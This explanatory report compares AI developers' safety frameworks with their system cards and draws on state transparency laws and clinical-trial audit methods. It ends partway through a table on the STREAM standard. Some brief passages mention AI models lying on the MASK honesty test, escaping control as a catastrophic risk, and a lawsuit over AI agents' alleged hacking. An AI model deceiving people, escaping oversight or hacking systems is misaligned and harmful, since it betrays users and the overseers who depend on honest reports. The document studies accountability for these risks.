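# Do AI developers' system cards report what their safety frameworks promise? How the gap is measured

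## Safety frameworks, system cards and what links them

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish two kinds of document about the dangers of those models. A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer sets out in advance which severe harms it will test its models for, which test results would count as alarming, and what it will do if it sees them. A system card, which some developers call a model card or model report, covers one particular model and is usually published on the day of release. It describes what the model can do, which tests the developer ran, what the results were, and which safeguards are in place.

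A safety framework contains a developer's promises, and the public would expect the system card to show that they were kept. Anyone can compare the two by listing the promises and counting how many appear in the card, but this is hard to do well. Frameworks mix firm duties with loose intentions and apply only to some models, and developers rewrite them. When a card omits a test, the developer may not have run it, or may have run it without reporting it.

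### What a framework contains

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025.

Most safety frameworks follow a similar logic. The developer names its categories of risk, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. For each category, it works out a threat model, which is a plausible route from something the model can do to a severe harm. It then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that route becomes possible. The developer commits to evaluations, which test how close a model is to the threshold, and to safeguards that must be ready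 once a model reaches it. Some safeguards restrict what users can get out of the model, while others protect its weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run a copy. A framework may also commit the developer to reporting what it found to its board, a government or the public.

The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR quotes has three such categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in the first category if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human help when connected to laboratory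 equipment. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Other developers define the threshold for the same danger differently. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training both to make or obtain such weapons and to deploy them. It reaches Google DeepMind's if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind compares this with a world without generative AI, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's definition has no explicit baseline. Two developers could therefore both report in their system cards that a model is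 below the threshold and mean different things.

The frameworks also differ in what they cover. METR looked for nine elements in twelve developers' frameworks. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a way of updating the policy. Eleven described security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to testing that draws out a model's full abilities, without which a reassuring result may only reflect a weak test. Meta's framework addressed cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's added harmful manipulation and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere and NVIDIA put more weight on risks specific to a field of use, such as discriminatory outputs, than on catastrophic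 risks. Publishing results is not among METR's nine elements. The closest is accountability, meaning oversight inside and outside the company, which a developer can have without promising to publish any results.

### What a system card contains

System cards grew out of the model card, a short factual summary that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in 2019 for machine-learning models of any kind. Cards for leading models are now much longer, some over a hundred pages. A full card outlines the model's training and reports its scores on standard benchmarks, how readily it refuses harmful requests, and the results of red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards. It also reports the dangerous-capability evaluations that the framework calls for and the developer's conclusion about which thresholds the model has reached. Developers decide how much of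 this to include.

The biology tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, are an example of the evidence involved. According to METR's summary, Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices, and tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen. It also measured the model's accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions. The developer then has to combine these three kinds of evidence about one threat into a single judgement of whether the model reaches its threshold.

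In the same month, OpenAI published its system card for deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI described its models, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. That wording is close to the High threshold that OpenAI wrote into its revised framework two months later. The link between the documents is clear here because the framework defines a threshold and the card reports how close the models are to it. A card with the same test scores and no such judgment would contain almost as much information but be far less useful to someone checking the framework.

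### How the promise became a duty

For most developers, the link between safety frameworks and system cards began as a pledge. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to assess whether their models have breached them and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Paragraph VII commits them to be publicly transparent about how they do this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. In a separate list of good practices, the companies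 say they will publicly report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, which is roughly what a system card does.

The signatories promised a framework and something like a system card, but not that the card would report on the framework point by point. The text contains no penalty for breaking these promises. By METR's count, four more companies have joined since. METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks includes ten of the original sixteen signatories. The six missing are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

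California turned the pledge into law with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The Act's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

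Under section 22757.12(a), in the copy held by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model assisting with weapons, autonomously committing a crime or cyberattack, or escaping control. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

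Subsection (c) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A large developer's report must include summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducted under its framework, the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. A system card that contains this information satisfies the requirement, so since January 2026 a card for such a model can be a legally required disclosure in California.

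A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. On the plain wording, a developer can now be penalized for not publishing a result it promised to publish, if the promise is in the framework it maintains for the Act. A company can have more than one framework, so it may be necessary to check which one that is. OpenAI, for example, has published both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework.

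The Act still leaves much out of public view. It requires summaries rather than full results. A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Developers send assessments of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them.

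New York and Illinois now have laws that closely resemble California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original article with one that follows California's, often word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, starts from the same template and adds a yearly audit.

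| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Framework | Publish it, comply with it, review it yearly | The same, with a description "in detail" | As in California |
| Report with each new model | Summaries of assessments, results and third-party involvement | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form |
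| Independent audit | None in the Act as passed | None in the Act | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Some small differences between the state laws matter when comparing documents. A California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. New York also sets up an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and may consider further publication requirements, so the duty there could grow without a new statute. The stated purpose of Illinois's machine-readable summaries is to make claims about models easier to verify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the law's general start in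 January 2027 and the framework duty a year later, but the subsection on transparency reports has no date of its own. Read literally, the law could require a developer to summarize assessments made under its framework a year before requiring it to have a framework.

The Illinois audit is the largest addition. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted material, reports whether the company has "substantially complied", and describes any material deviation. The company then has thirty days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit's purpose as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. California also adopted laws on independent AI audits in 2026. The governor's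 office described them as the first such standards in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026).

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory writes a safety framework and, for each model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk, a Safety and Security Model Report. The signatory sends the full report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The public gets at most a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A signatory that publishes a brief system card may therefore have given the AI Office a more detailed report that outsiders cannot read.

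### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

A complaint that a developer's "safety reporting is poor" could be about any of three things, and fixing one may not improve the others.

A framework's quality depends on whether it promises the right things, which means whether its thresholds are sensible, its tests could detect the danger, and its safeguards would hold. Judging this takes expertise in biology or computer security, and a reader can do it before any model exists. Completeness of reporting is the share of a common checklist that a system card covers, whatever its developer promised. Adherence is how many of the framework's commitments that apply to a model are fulfilled in that model's card.

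A system card's score for completeness can differ widely from its score for adherence to the developer's safety framework. Suppose an outsider draws up a checklist of twenty items that every card ought to contain. One developer's card covers eighteen of them but meets three of the five reporting commitments in the developer's framework, so it scores 90 per cent for completeness and 60 per cent for adherence. A rival's card covers eight of the items and meets both of the reporting commitments in the rival's framework, so it scores 40 per cent for completeness and 100 per cent for adherence. Which company reports better depends on the measure used, and neither measure shows whether either company set its thresholds in the right place.

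An outsider's score and a developer's adherence rate have different denominators. The outsider chooses the checklist, while the developer chooses its own commitments and can raise its adherence by making fewer of them. The state laws strengthen that incentive. If breaking its own framework can cost a developer a million dollars, a cautious lawyer will prefer "may" to "will". New York's requirement for detail works against this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faces in putting SB 53 into effect.

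The drafters at Seoul already distinguished a framework's adequacy from a developer's adherence to it. In paragraph VIII, they asked companies to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing each. American legislators have mostly focused on adherence. SB 53 and its successors list the topics a framework must address and then hold the developer to whatever it wrote, and the Illinois auditor checks compliance with those same requirements. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair reason to leave thresholds out of statute, but without them a developer with a weak framework can comply in full.

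The European Code partly regulates quality. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes alongside the Californian text, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The Californian provision requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, so a description of an unmeasurable threshold might well satisfy it.

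### The parallel with clinical trials

Medical researchers have worked with a similar pair of documents for decades. Before a clinical trial begins, the investigators write a protocol that fixes the treatment, the number of patients, the outcomes they will measure and the method of analysis. Afterwards they publish a report, normally in a journal. The SPIRIT guideline lists what a protocol should contain, and the CONSORT guideline lists what the report of a randomised trial should contain. The groups behind them revised both in 2025, SPIRIT to 34 items and CONSORT to 30. Checking a published trial against CONSORT measures completeness, while checking it against its own protocol, for instance to see whether the main outcome is still the one the investigators planned, measures something close to adherence. Safety frameworks and system cards resemble these documents in the most important respects,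 since the same party writes a promise before the results and a report after them, and has an interest in how the results look.

The parallel with medicine is weaker in other respects. Researchers who study trial reports can draw on thousands of trials by thousands of teams, whereas METR found twelve frameworks, so one company's habits can shift any average. A protocol usually governs one trial, but a framework governs every model its developer releases until the next revision. One badly worded commitment will therefore affect many comparisons, and ten cards from one company are not ten independent observations. SPIRIT covers what a protocol should include, not whether the trial is a good idea, so medicine offers less help with the quality of frameworks than with the other two quantities. A journal editor can also demand a completed CONSORT checklist and reject a trial report, whereas a developer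 posts its system card on its own website when it chooses to release the model. The closest equivalent to an editor in the three state laws is the Illinois auditor, who comes once a year and may first see a card months after the public has started using the model.

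## The case for checking each system card against its developer's own framework

The most direct way to audit a system card is to compare it with its developer's own framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, works this way. Its public tracker, Watchtower, records changes to the companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, takes a similar view of California's law. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), he says companies may choose whatever rules they like, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

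### Why a developer's own words make a good standard

A critic who says a card lacks some test normally has to show first that the test belongs there. The company can reply that the test is uninformative, too expensive or meant for another kind of model, and the argument then turns to biology or computer security, where the company employs many of the experts. If the company promised the test in its own framework, it has mostly given up these replies, because it chose the wording, knew its models and could have left the promise out. The auditor then has to show only that the promise applied to this model and that the card does not fulfill it.

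The law has strengthened the case for this check since January 2026, when SB 53 began requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. An adherence audit now looks for something close to what California's Attorney General would have to prove in court, whereas falling short of a think tank's checklist does not by itself break the law. It is still unclear how much the requirement matters in practice. The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes allegations of inadequate safeguards and obstructed investigations and does not mention SB 53.

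Watchdogs also like the method because anyone can check the result. In the case Johnston was discussing, OpenAI had said in its published framework that it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards that followed, though OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law. A reader with no technical training can check Forlini's finding by searching the cards for the tiers.

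The comparison is easier still when a promise contains a number. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a MASK score of 71.9 per cent, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's case. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The disagreement is real but narrow, because xAI had chosen both the test and the threshold itself, so nobody had to argue about whether they were the right ones.

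### Comparing a trial's protocol with its publication

Medical researchers call their version of this method a protocol-publication comparison. They list what the investigators said in the protocol they would measure, then look for each item in the published article.

Comparing a trial's published results with its plan can reveal selective reporting. Suppose a treatment has no effect and a trial measures twenty independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks statistically significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Naming the main outcome in advance keeps the risk of a false positive on it at 5 per cent. If the investigators instead choose it after seeing the results, the article can look just the same, and only someone who has the plan can tell the difference. Similarly, a developer could run twenty tests and describe only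 the twelve most reassuring in a long, thorough-looking system card. A reader would need a prior list of the twenty to notice that eight were missing.

In the classic study, *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (JAMA, 2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues retrieved 1,403 applications made in 1994 and 1995 to the research ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg in Denmark. Of these, 274 were protocols for randomised trials, and 102 of those trials had led to at least one journal article by 2003.

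Chan and colleagues defined an outcome as any variable that the investigators meant to compare between the randomised groups to judge benefit or harm. If the investigators had amended the protocol, the team followed the amendment. The team then looked for each outcome in all the articles from the trial and graded how well it was reported. A fully reported outcome had enough data for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several trials. A partially reported one had some of those data, a qualitatively reported one had only a P value or a remark about significance, and an unreported one had nothing. The team traced 3,736 outcomes across the 102 trials.

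In the median trial, the authors left half of the benefit outcomes and 65 per cent of the harm outcomes incompletely reported. The odds of full reporting were higher when a result was statistically significant, 2.4 times as high for benefit outcomes and 4.7 times as high for harm outcomes. An odds ratio of 2.4 would result if, for example, authors fully reported 71 per cent of their significant results and 50 per cent of the others.

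The best-known figure concerns primary outcomes, which are supposed to determine a trial's conclusion. Of the 82 trials whose protocol or article named at least one, 51 (62 per cent) had a major discrepancy between the two. In 26 trials, an article reported a planned primary outcome as a lesser one, and in 20 it left one out. In 12 trials, an article presented a lesser outcome as primary, and in 11 it presented a primary outcome that the protocol did not mention. Some trials had more than one of these problems. None of the articles acknowledged that the protocol had changed.

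Sixteen of the 51 trials had changes that favoured significant results, 14 had changes that favoured non-significant ones, and in the rest the direction was mixed or unknown. The 62 per cent figure therefore should not be read as a rate of cheating. The protocol was sometimes at fault, since in four of the ten trials where an unlabelled outcome later became primary, it had not named any primary outcome. Comparing two documents can show that they differ, and comparing enough pairs can show a pattern in the differences, but this is weak evidence of motive in a particular case.

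Chan and colleagues also asked the trials' authors whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Only 49 of 102 replied, and 42 of those 49 said no, although the team already had clear evidence of unreported outcomes from the protocols and articles for all 42. When the team sent the authors a list of these outcomes, nobody added to it. Some authors may have forgotten or misunderstood the question, but either way their answers were a poor substitute for the documents. Those who explained why they had omitted results on benefit most often cited a lack of statistical significance, clinical importance or space.

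Other teams have found the same thing. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* reports that, by 2008, comparisons with protocols had found that 40 to 62 per cent of studies had changed, introduced or omitted a primary outcome. The differences extend to methods. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* includes a second study by Chan, from 2008, which found unacknowledged differences in the handling of missing data in 39 of 49 trials, and in subgroup analyses in all 25 trials where these could be compared.

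An auditor of AI companies has an easier job than Chan did in one respect, because the companies post their safety frameworks on their websites. The Danish protocols were in committee paper files, and Chan's team could study them only because the committees gave it access.

### COMPare and the editors

Chan's team published its findings years after the trials, with no names attached. Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford wanted to see what would happen if researchers checked trials as they appeared and reported each discrepancy to the journal. Their study, *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), covered all 67 trials published over six weeks in late 2015 in five leading journals: the New England Journal of Medicine, The Lancet, JAMA, the BMJ and Annals of Internal Medicine. All five were officially listed as endorsing the CONSORT reporting guideline, under which authors should report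 every outcome they specified in advance and disclose and explain any change.

For each trial, a researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. If there was none, the researcher used the entry in a public trial register from before that date. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior academic then repeated the extraction in full. The team did not require identical wording, and it counted an outcome as correctly reported if the authors had declared a change to it. Assessing a trial took between one and seven hours.

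| What COMPare checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Primary outcomes specified in advance | 97, of which authors correctly reported 76% |
| Secondary outcomes specified in advance | 818, of which authors correctly reported 55% |
| New outcomes added without notice | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Trials that needed a correction letter | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Letters that journals published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

The New England Journal and JAMA rejected every letter. The Lancet printed most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days, while Annals and the BMJ posted theirs online immediately. Performance varied a great deal between journals, but some of the averages are based on very few trials, with only three from the BMJ and five from Annals.

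AI developers could make most of the editors' objections too. The New England Journal denied that it had ever required authors to comply with CONSORT. Its editors and JAMA's cited a lack of space, but the average article had room for about five unplanned outcomes. JAMA's editors considered errors in a register the responsibility of the people who run it. The editors of Annals wrote that plans can turn out to be mistaken and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". CONSORT allows changes as long as authors disclose them, so that objection would only work against a rule that forbade changes.

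The New England Journal's editors also gave reporters a list of six errors that they believed COMPare had made on a single trial. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. One concerned a hepatitis C treatment, for which the investigators had planned to report how many patients were free of detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. The editors pointed to a table of week-four results, but those results were from the fourth week of treatment. This example weakens the claim that anyone can verify a missing item. The claim holds for a risk tier or a percentage, but less obviously for a promise to test for "uplift" to a novice, because a reader has to know what would count as such a test.

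The COMPare team recorded 756 discrepancies and learned that it had coded two of them wrongly. In both cases the article reported the result in quite different wording. An error rate of 0.26 per cent is impressive, but it includes only the errors that somebody noticed. The team had published its coding sheets, so the people most motivated to find mistakes could check them. In Chan's study, a recheck of 20 trials led to corrections for 21 of 362 outcomes, about 6 per cent, and 15 of the 21 were in one trial.

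The trials' authors were more willing than the editors to engage. In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed replies from 20 research teams to the 23 published letters, and judged that nearly all contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Several authors defended their articles by pointing to another version of the plan. One trial had different sets of "pre-specified" outcomes in two registers and a protocol, all from about the same time. Another team replied that it would publish the missing results later, as stated in its article, but COMPare found no such statement there. Goldacre's group was judging replies to its own criticism, so its verdict is not neutral, but it made the correspondence public.

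### Carrying the method over to system cards

To apply this procedure to AI, an auditor would start with the version of the framework that governed the model on its release date. The auditor would list each reporting commitment and any conditions on it, and set aside the commitments that do not apply to the model. They would then search the card for each remaining commitment and record whether the developer fulfilled it wholly, partly or not at all, with the relevant passage beside each judgement. COMPare's experience suggests having a second person repeat the work and publishing the full coding sheet, so that the developer can contest particular entries.

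Two of COMPare's rules need rethinking for system cards. COMPare counts a declared change in a trial report as correct reporting. A developer that writes "we did not run the test our framework requires" has been honest with its readers, and that deserves recording. But it has still not done what it promised, and SB 53 requires it to comply with its framework, so it would be better to give declared departures their own category. COMPare also objected to unplanned outcomes, because authors can pick the ones that make the treatment look good. An extra safety test in a system card is usually welcome, and is a concern mainly when it replaces a test that the developer promised and did not report.

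### The nearest precedent in AI

The closest researchers have come to such an audit of AI companies is a study of a different set of promises. In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen companies to make eight voluntary commitments on matters such as red-teaming, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) set out to score all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

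The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, which gave 480 pairs of company and indicator. They accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. A company scored one point on an indicator if this evidence was enough to show that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers scored every pair independently, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6 per cent), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The wording of the commitments was a main cause of disagreement.

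The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3. The weakest area was the security of model weights, on which eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for this area as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the paper also reports that no company earned full marks on the three indicators. Even if the other five companies had earned two points each, the average would be just under 21 per cent.

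The study's difficulties are its most useful lessons for auditing system cards. Watermarking and provenance, the labelling of AI-generated sound and images, scored highest, at 92.2 per cent. Many of those points went to companies that make no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9 per cent. Counting inapplicable promises as kept inflates scores, so an audit has to exclude them before calculating percentages.

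Vague promises caused a similar problem. The companies had committed to "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta received the point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They doubted whether such broad commitments mean anything.

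The study scored companies' public conduct in general, using blog posts, policies and research papers alongside model documentation, so it was not an audit of system cards. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company that scored zero for weight security may protect its weights well without disclosing how. The companies had also all signed the same text, whatever their business. Wang and colleagues point out that some had promised to protect model weights even though they largely did not develop models. This is a reason to use each developer's own framework, which should at least fit the company that wrote it.

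### Promising little and scoring well

The main objection to the method is that it rewards developers who promise little. Suppose a framework contains ten reporting commitments and the developer's card fulfils seven, for a score of 70 per cent. If the developer then deletes the three it missed, its next card will score 100 per cent with the same contents. Weakening the wording of those three would raise the score nearly as much, because a promise to report results "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break.

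The Midas Project makes this objection itself. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law, separate from its older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. She writes that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with it, because Anthropic designed it "to be easy to pass". On her reading, the law binds Anthropic only to vague promises, so an audit against the legal document alone would not show whether Anthropic had kept its more detailed ones.

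Supporters reply that an adherence score should be read alongside a score for the framework's content, of the kind several outside groups already produce. A company with a thin framework and perfect adherence would then look different from one with a demanding framework and a few lapses. Averaging the two scores would be a mistake because it would hide that difference. An auditor can also reduce the problem within the adherence score by giving the count along with the percentage ("seven of ten", then "seven of seven") and by listing separately any promises too vague to test, instead of counting them as kept. Goldacre and colleagues suggest much the same for trials. If a trial's plan is too imprecise to check whether it was followed, they want the published report to say that the outcomes were inadequately pre-specified, because vagueness leaves as much room for bias as misreporting does.

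This seems to be the right answer, but it gives up some of the method's appeal. To score a framework's content, somebody has to decide what a good framework contains, and the company can dispute that decision in all the ways that holding it to its own promises was supposed to prevent. Gallagher accepts this and wants outside standards for the frameworks themselves. Her model is financial reporting, where an expert board overseen by a federal regulator, rather than the companies, writes the accounting rules.

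## The case for scoring every system card against one reporting standard

Several groups of researchers want outsiders to write one checklist and apply it to every developer's system cards.

Two companies that each keep 70 per cent of their reporting commitments may still publish very different information, and a company that made no commitments has no adherence score. A shared checklist puts every company on one scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is a simple example, a table comparing what seven developers reported about dangerous capabilities. For biology and chemistry, the institute rated the detail on Claude 4 Opus as high, with more than ten evaluations, and the detail on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate, and it entered "None" for DeepSeek's R1.

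A shared checklist also keeps developers from scoring better by making vague promises. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's promise to publish "key information" about how it evaluates and deploys its models. Almost any system card would keep that promise. If an outside standard lists the required information item by item, the wording of the promise no longer affects the score.

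The most important argument for a single standard is that a developer can keep its promises without giving readers the details they need to judge a result. A developer that promised to run a virology test and publish the result keeps its promise by printing "59 per cent". The reader still cannot tell whether an expert would score higher or lower, how many questions there were, or whether the model's safeguards were on during the test. If the framework does not mention such details, an adherence audit will not show that they are missing.

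### Turning a guideline into a scoring form

Turning a list of good reporting practices into a measuring instrument takes a lot of work, because readers can disagree about whether a document satisfies an item. Like CONSORT, the 2015 medical guideline TRIPOD gives authors a list of items to include. Its 22 items are for papers on prediction models, the formulas that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease. Under the first item, the title should identify the study as developing or validating a model and name the target population and the outcome. If a title omits only the population, one reader might tick the item and another might not.

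In 2019 Heus, Damen and Pajouheshnia published *Assessing adherence of prediction model reports to the TRIPOD guideline*, a form that settles in advance how to score a partly reported item. It splits each item into elements, single statements that a reader can mark as true or false of the paper. The title item has four elements and the abstract item has twelve. A paper usually earns the point for an item only if it contains every element, so a title that omits the population scores zero.

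Readers can also mark some elements as "referenced" if the paper explicitly cites another publication for the information. The form allows this for a few items, such as the definition of the outcome, but not for others, such as the basic study design, which has to be in the paper itself.

The last possible answer is "not applicable", and the form treats it in two ways. If a single element does not apply, it does not count against the paper. A study with no missing data does not lose a point for failing to explain how it filled the gaps, as long as it states that nothing was missing. If a whole item does not apply, the item drops out of the calculation. The overall score is therefore

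score = items reported in full ÷ items that apply to this paper.

A paper is scored out of 30 items if it either develops a model or validates an existing one on new patients, and out of 36 if it does both. Five of the items can be left out when they do not apply. If a development paper reports 14 items in full and two others do not apply, it scores 14 out of 28, or 50 per cent. Counting the two inapplicable items as failures would lower the score to 47 per cent, and counting them as successes would raise it to 53 per cent. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments counted inapplicable items as successes when it gave companies that made no images credit for labelling them.

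The TRIPOD form partly shares this problem. One item covers blinding, which means keeping the people who record the outcome unaware of the information the model uses. A paper automatically gets the point for this item if the outcome leaves no room for interpretation, as with death from any cause.

*Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (Heus, Damen and colleagues, 2018) applied rules of this kind to 146 papers from leading journals in 37 clinical fields. The papers contained 170 scorable models. The median paper reported 44 per cent of the applicable items in full, with a range of 16 to 81 per cent. Blinding of the outcome was scored as reported for 28 per cent of the models, or about 48. Automatic points may account for almost half of those 48, since 23 of the 170 models predicted death from any cause.

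Authors did best on the items that take a sentence or two of prose, such as the source of their data (reported for 95 per cent of models) and an overall interpretation (96 per cent). They printed the complete formula, which doctors need to use the model, for 17 per cent. Reporting was no better in papers with larger samples or in more prestigious journals. The study measured only completeness, and all these papers appeared before TRIPOD, so none of their authors had broken a promise to follow it.

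The scoring rule is much of the reason some figures are so low. Only three of the 170 models had a complete abstract, which requires all twelve elements. But if authors included each element 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 0.8^12, or about 7 per cent, of abstracts would be complete. An all-or-nothing rule makes an item with many elements look far worse than an item with few, even when authors are equally careful with both. Anyone comparing items scored this way should first check how many elements each one has.

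Fixed rules let different teams produce comparable numbers. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* reports a median adherence to TRIPOD of 57 per cent across 140 radiology studies, with a range from 30 to 87. This figure and the 44 per cent measure similar things, but the fields differ, so the gap is not good evidence of improvement. Only one of the 140 studies included a completed TRIPOD checklist, and it scored 52 per cent, below the median, so a checklist that authors complete themselves is not a substitute for assessment by an outside reader.

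The forms are also getting longer. In *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, De Kanter, Kaul and colleagues describe a successor for prediction models that use machine learning. It has 37 main items and 136 elements, and some of the scoring is automatic. Heus and colleagues recommend that designers of such forms use specific, unambiguously worded elements and decide when each one applies before scoring starts.

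### STREAM

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, applies this approach to system cards. The team included people from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute GovAI. Three lead authors separately expanded a checklist that one of their co-authors had used on earlier cards, then merged the results. They revised the draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

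The standard's first version covers only benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions and tasks, that measure dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It was not designed for red-teaming or for uplift trials with human participants. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what the card should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
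| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions and the answer format |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model took the test, and with which safeguards |
| Model performance | 3 | The margin of error and the number of runs |
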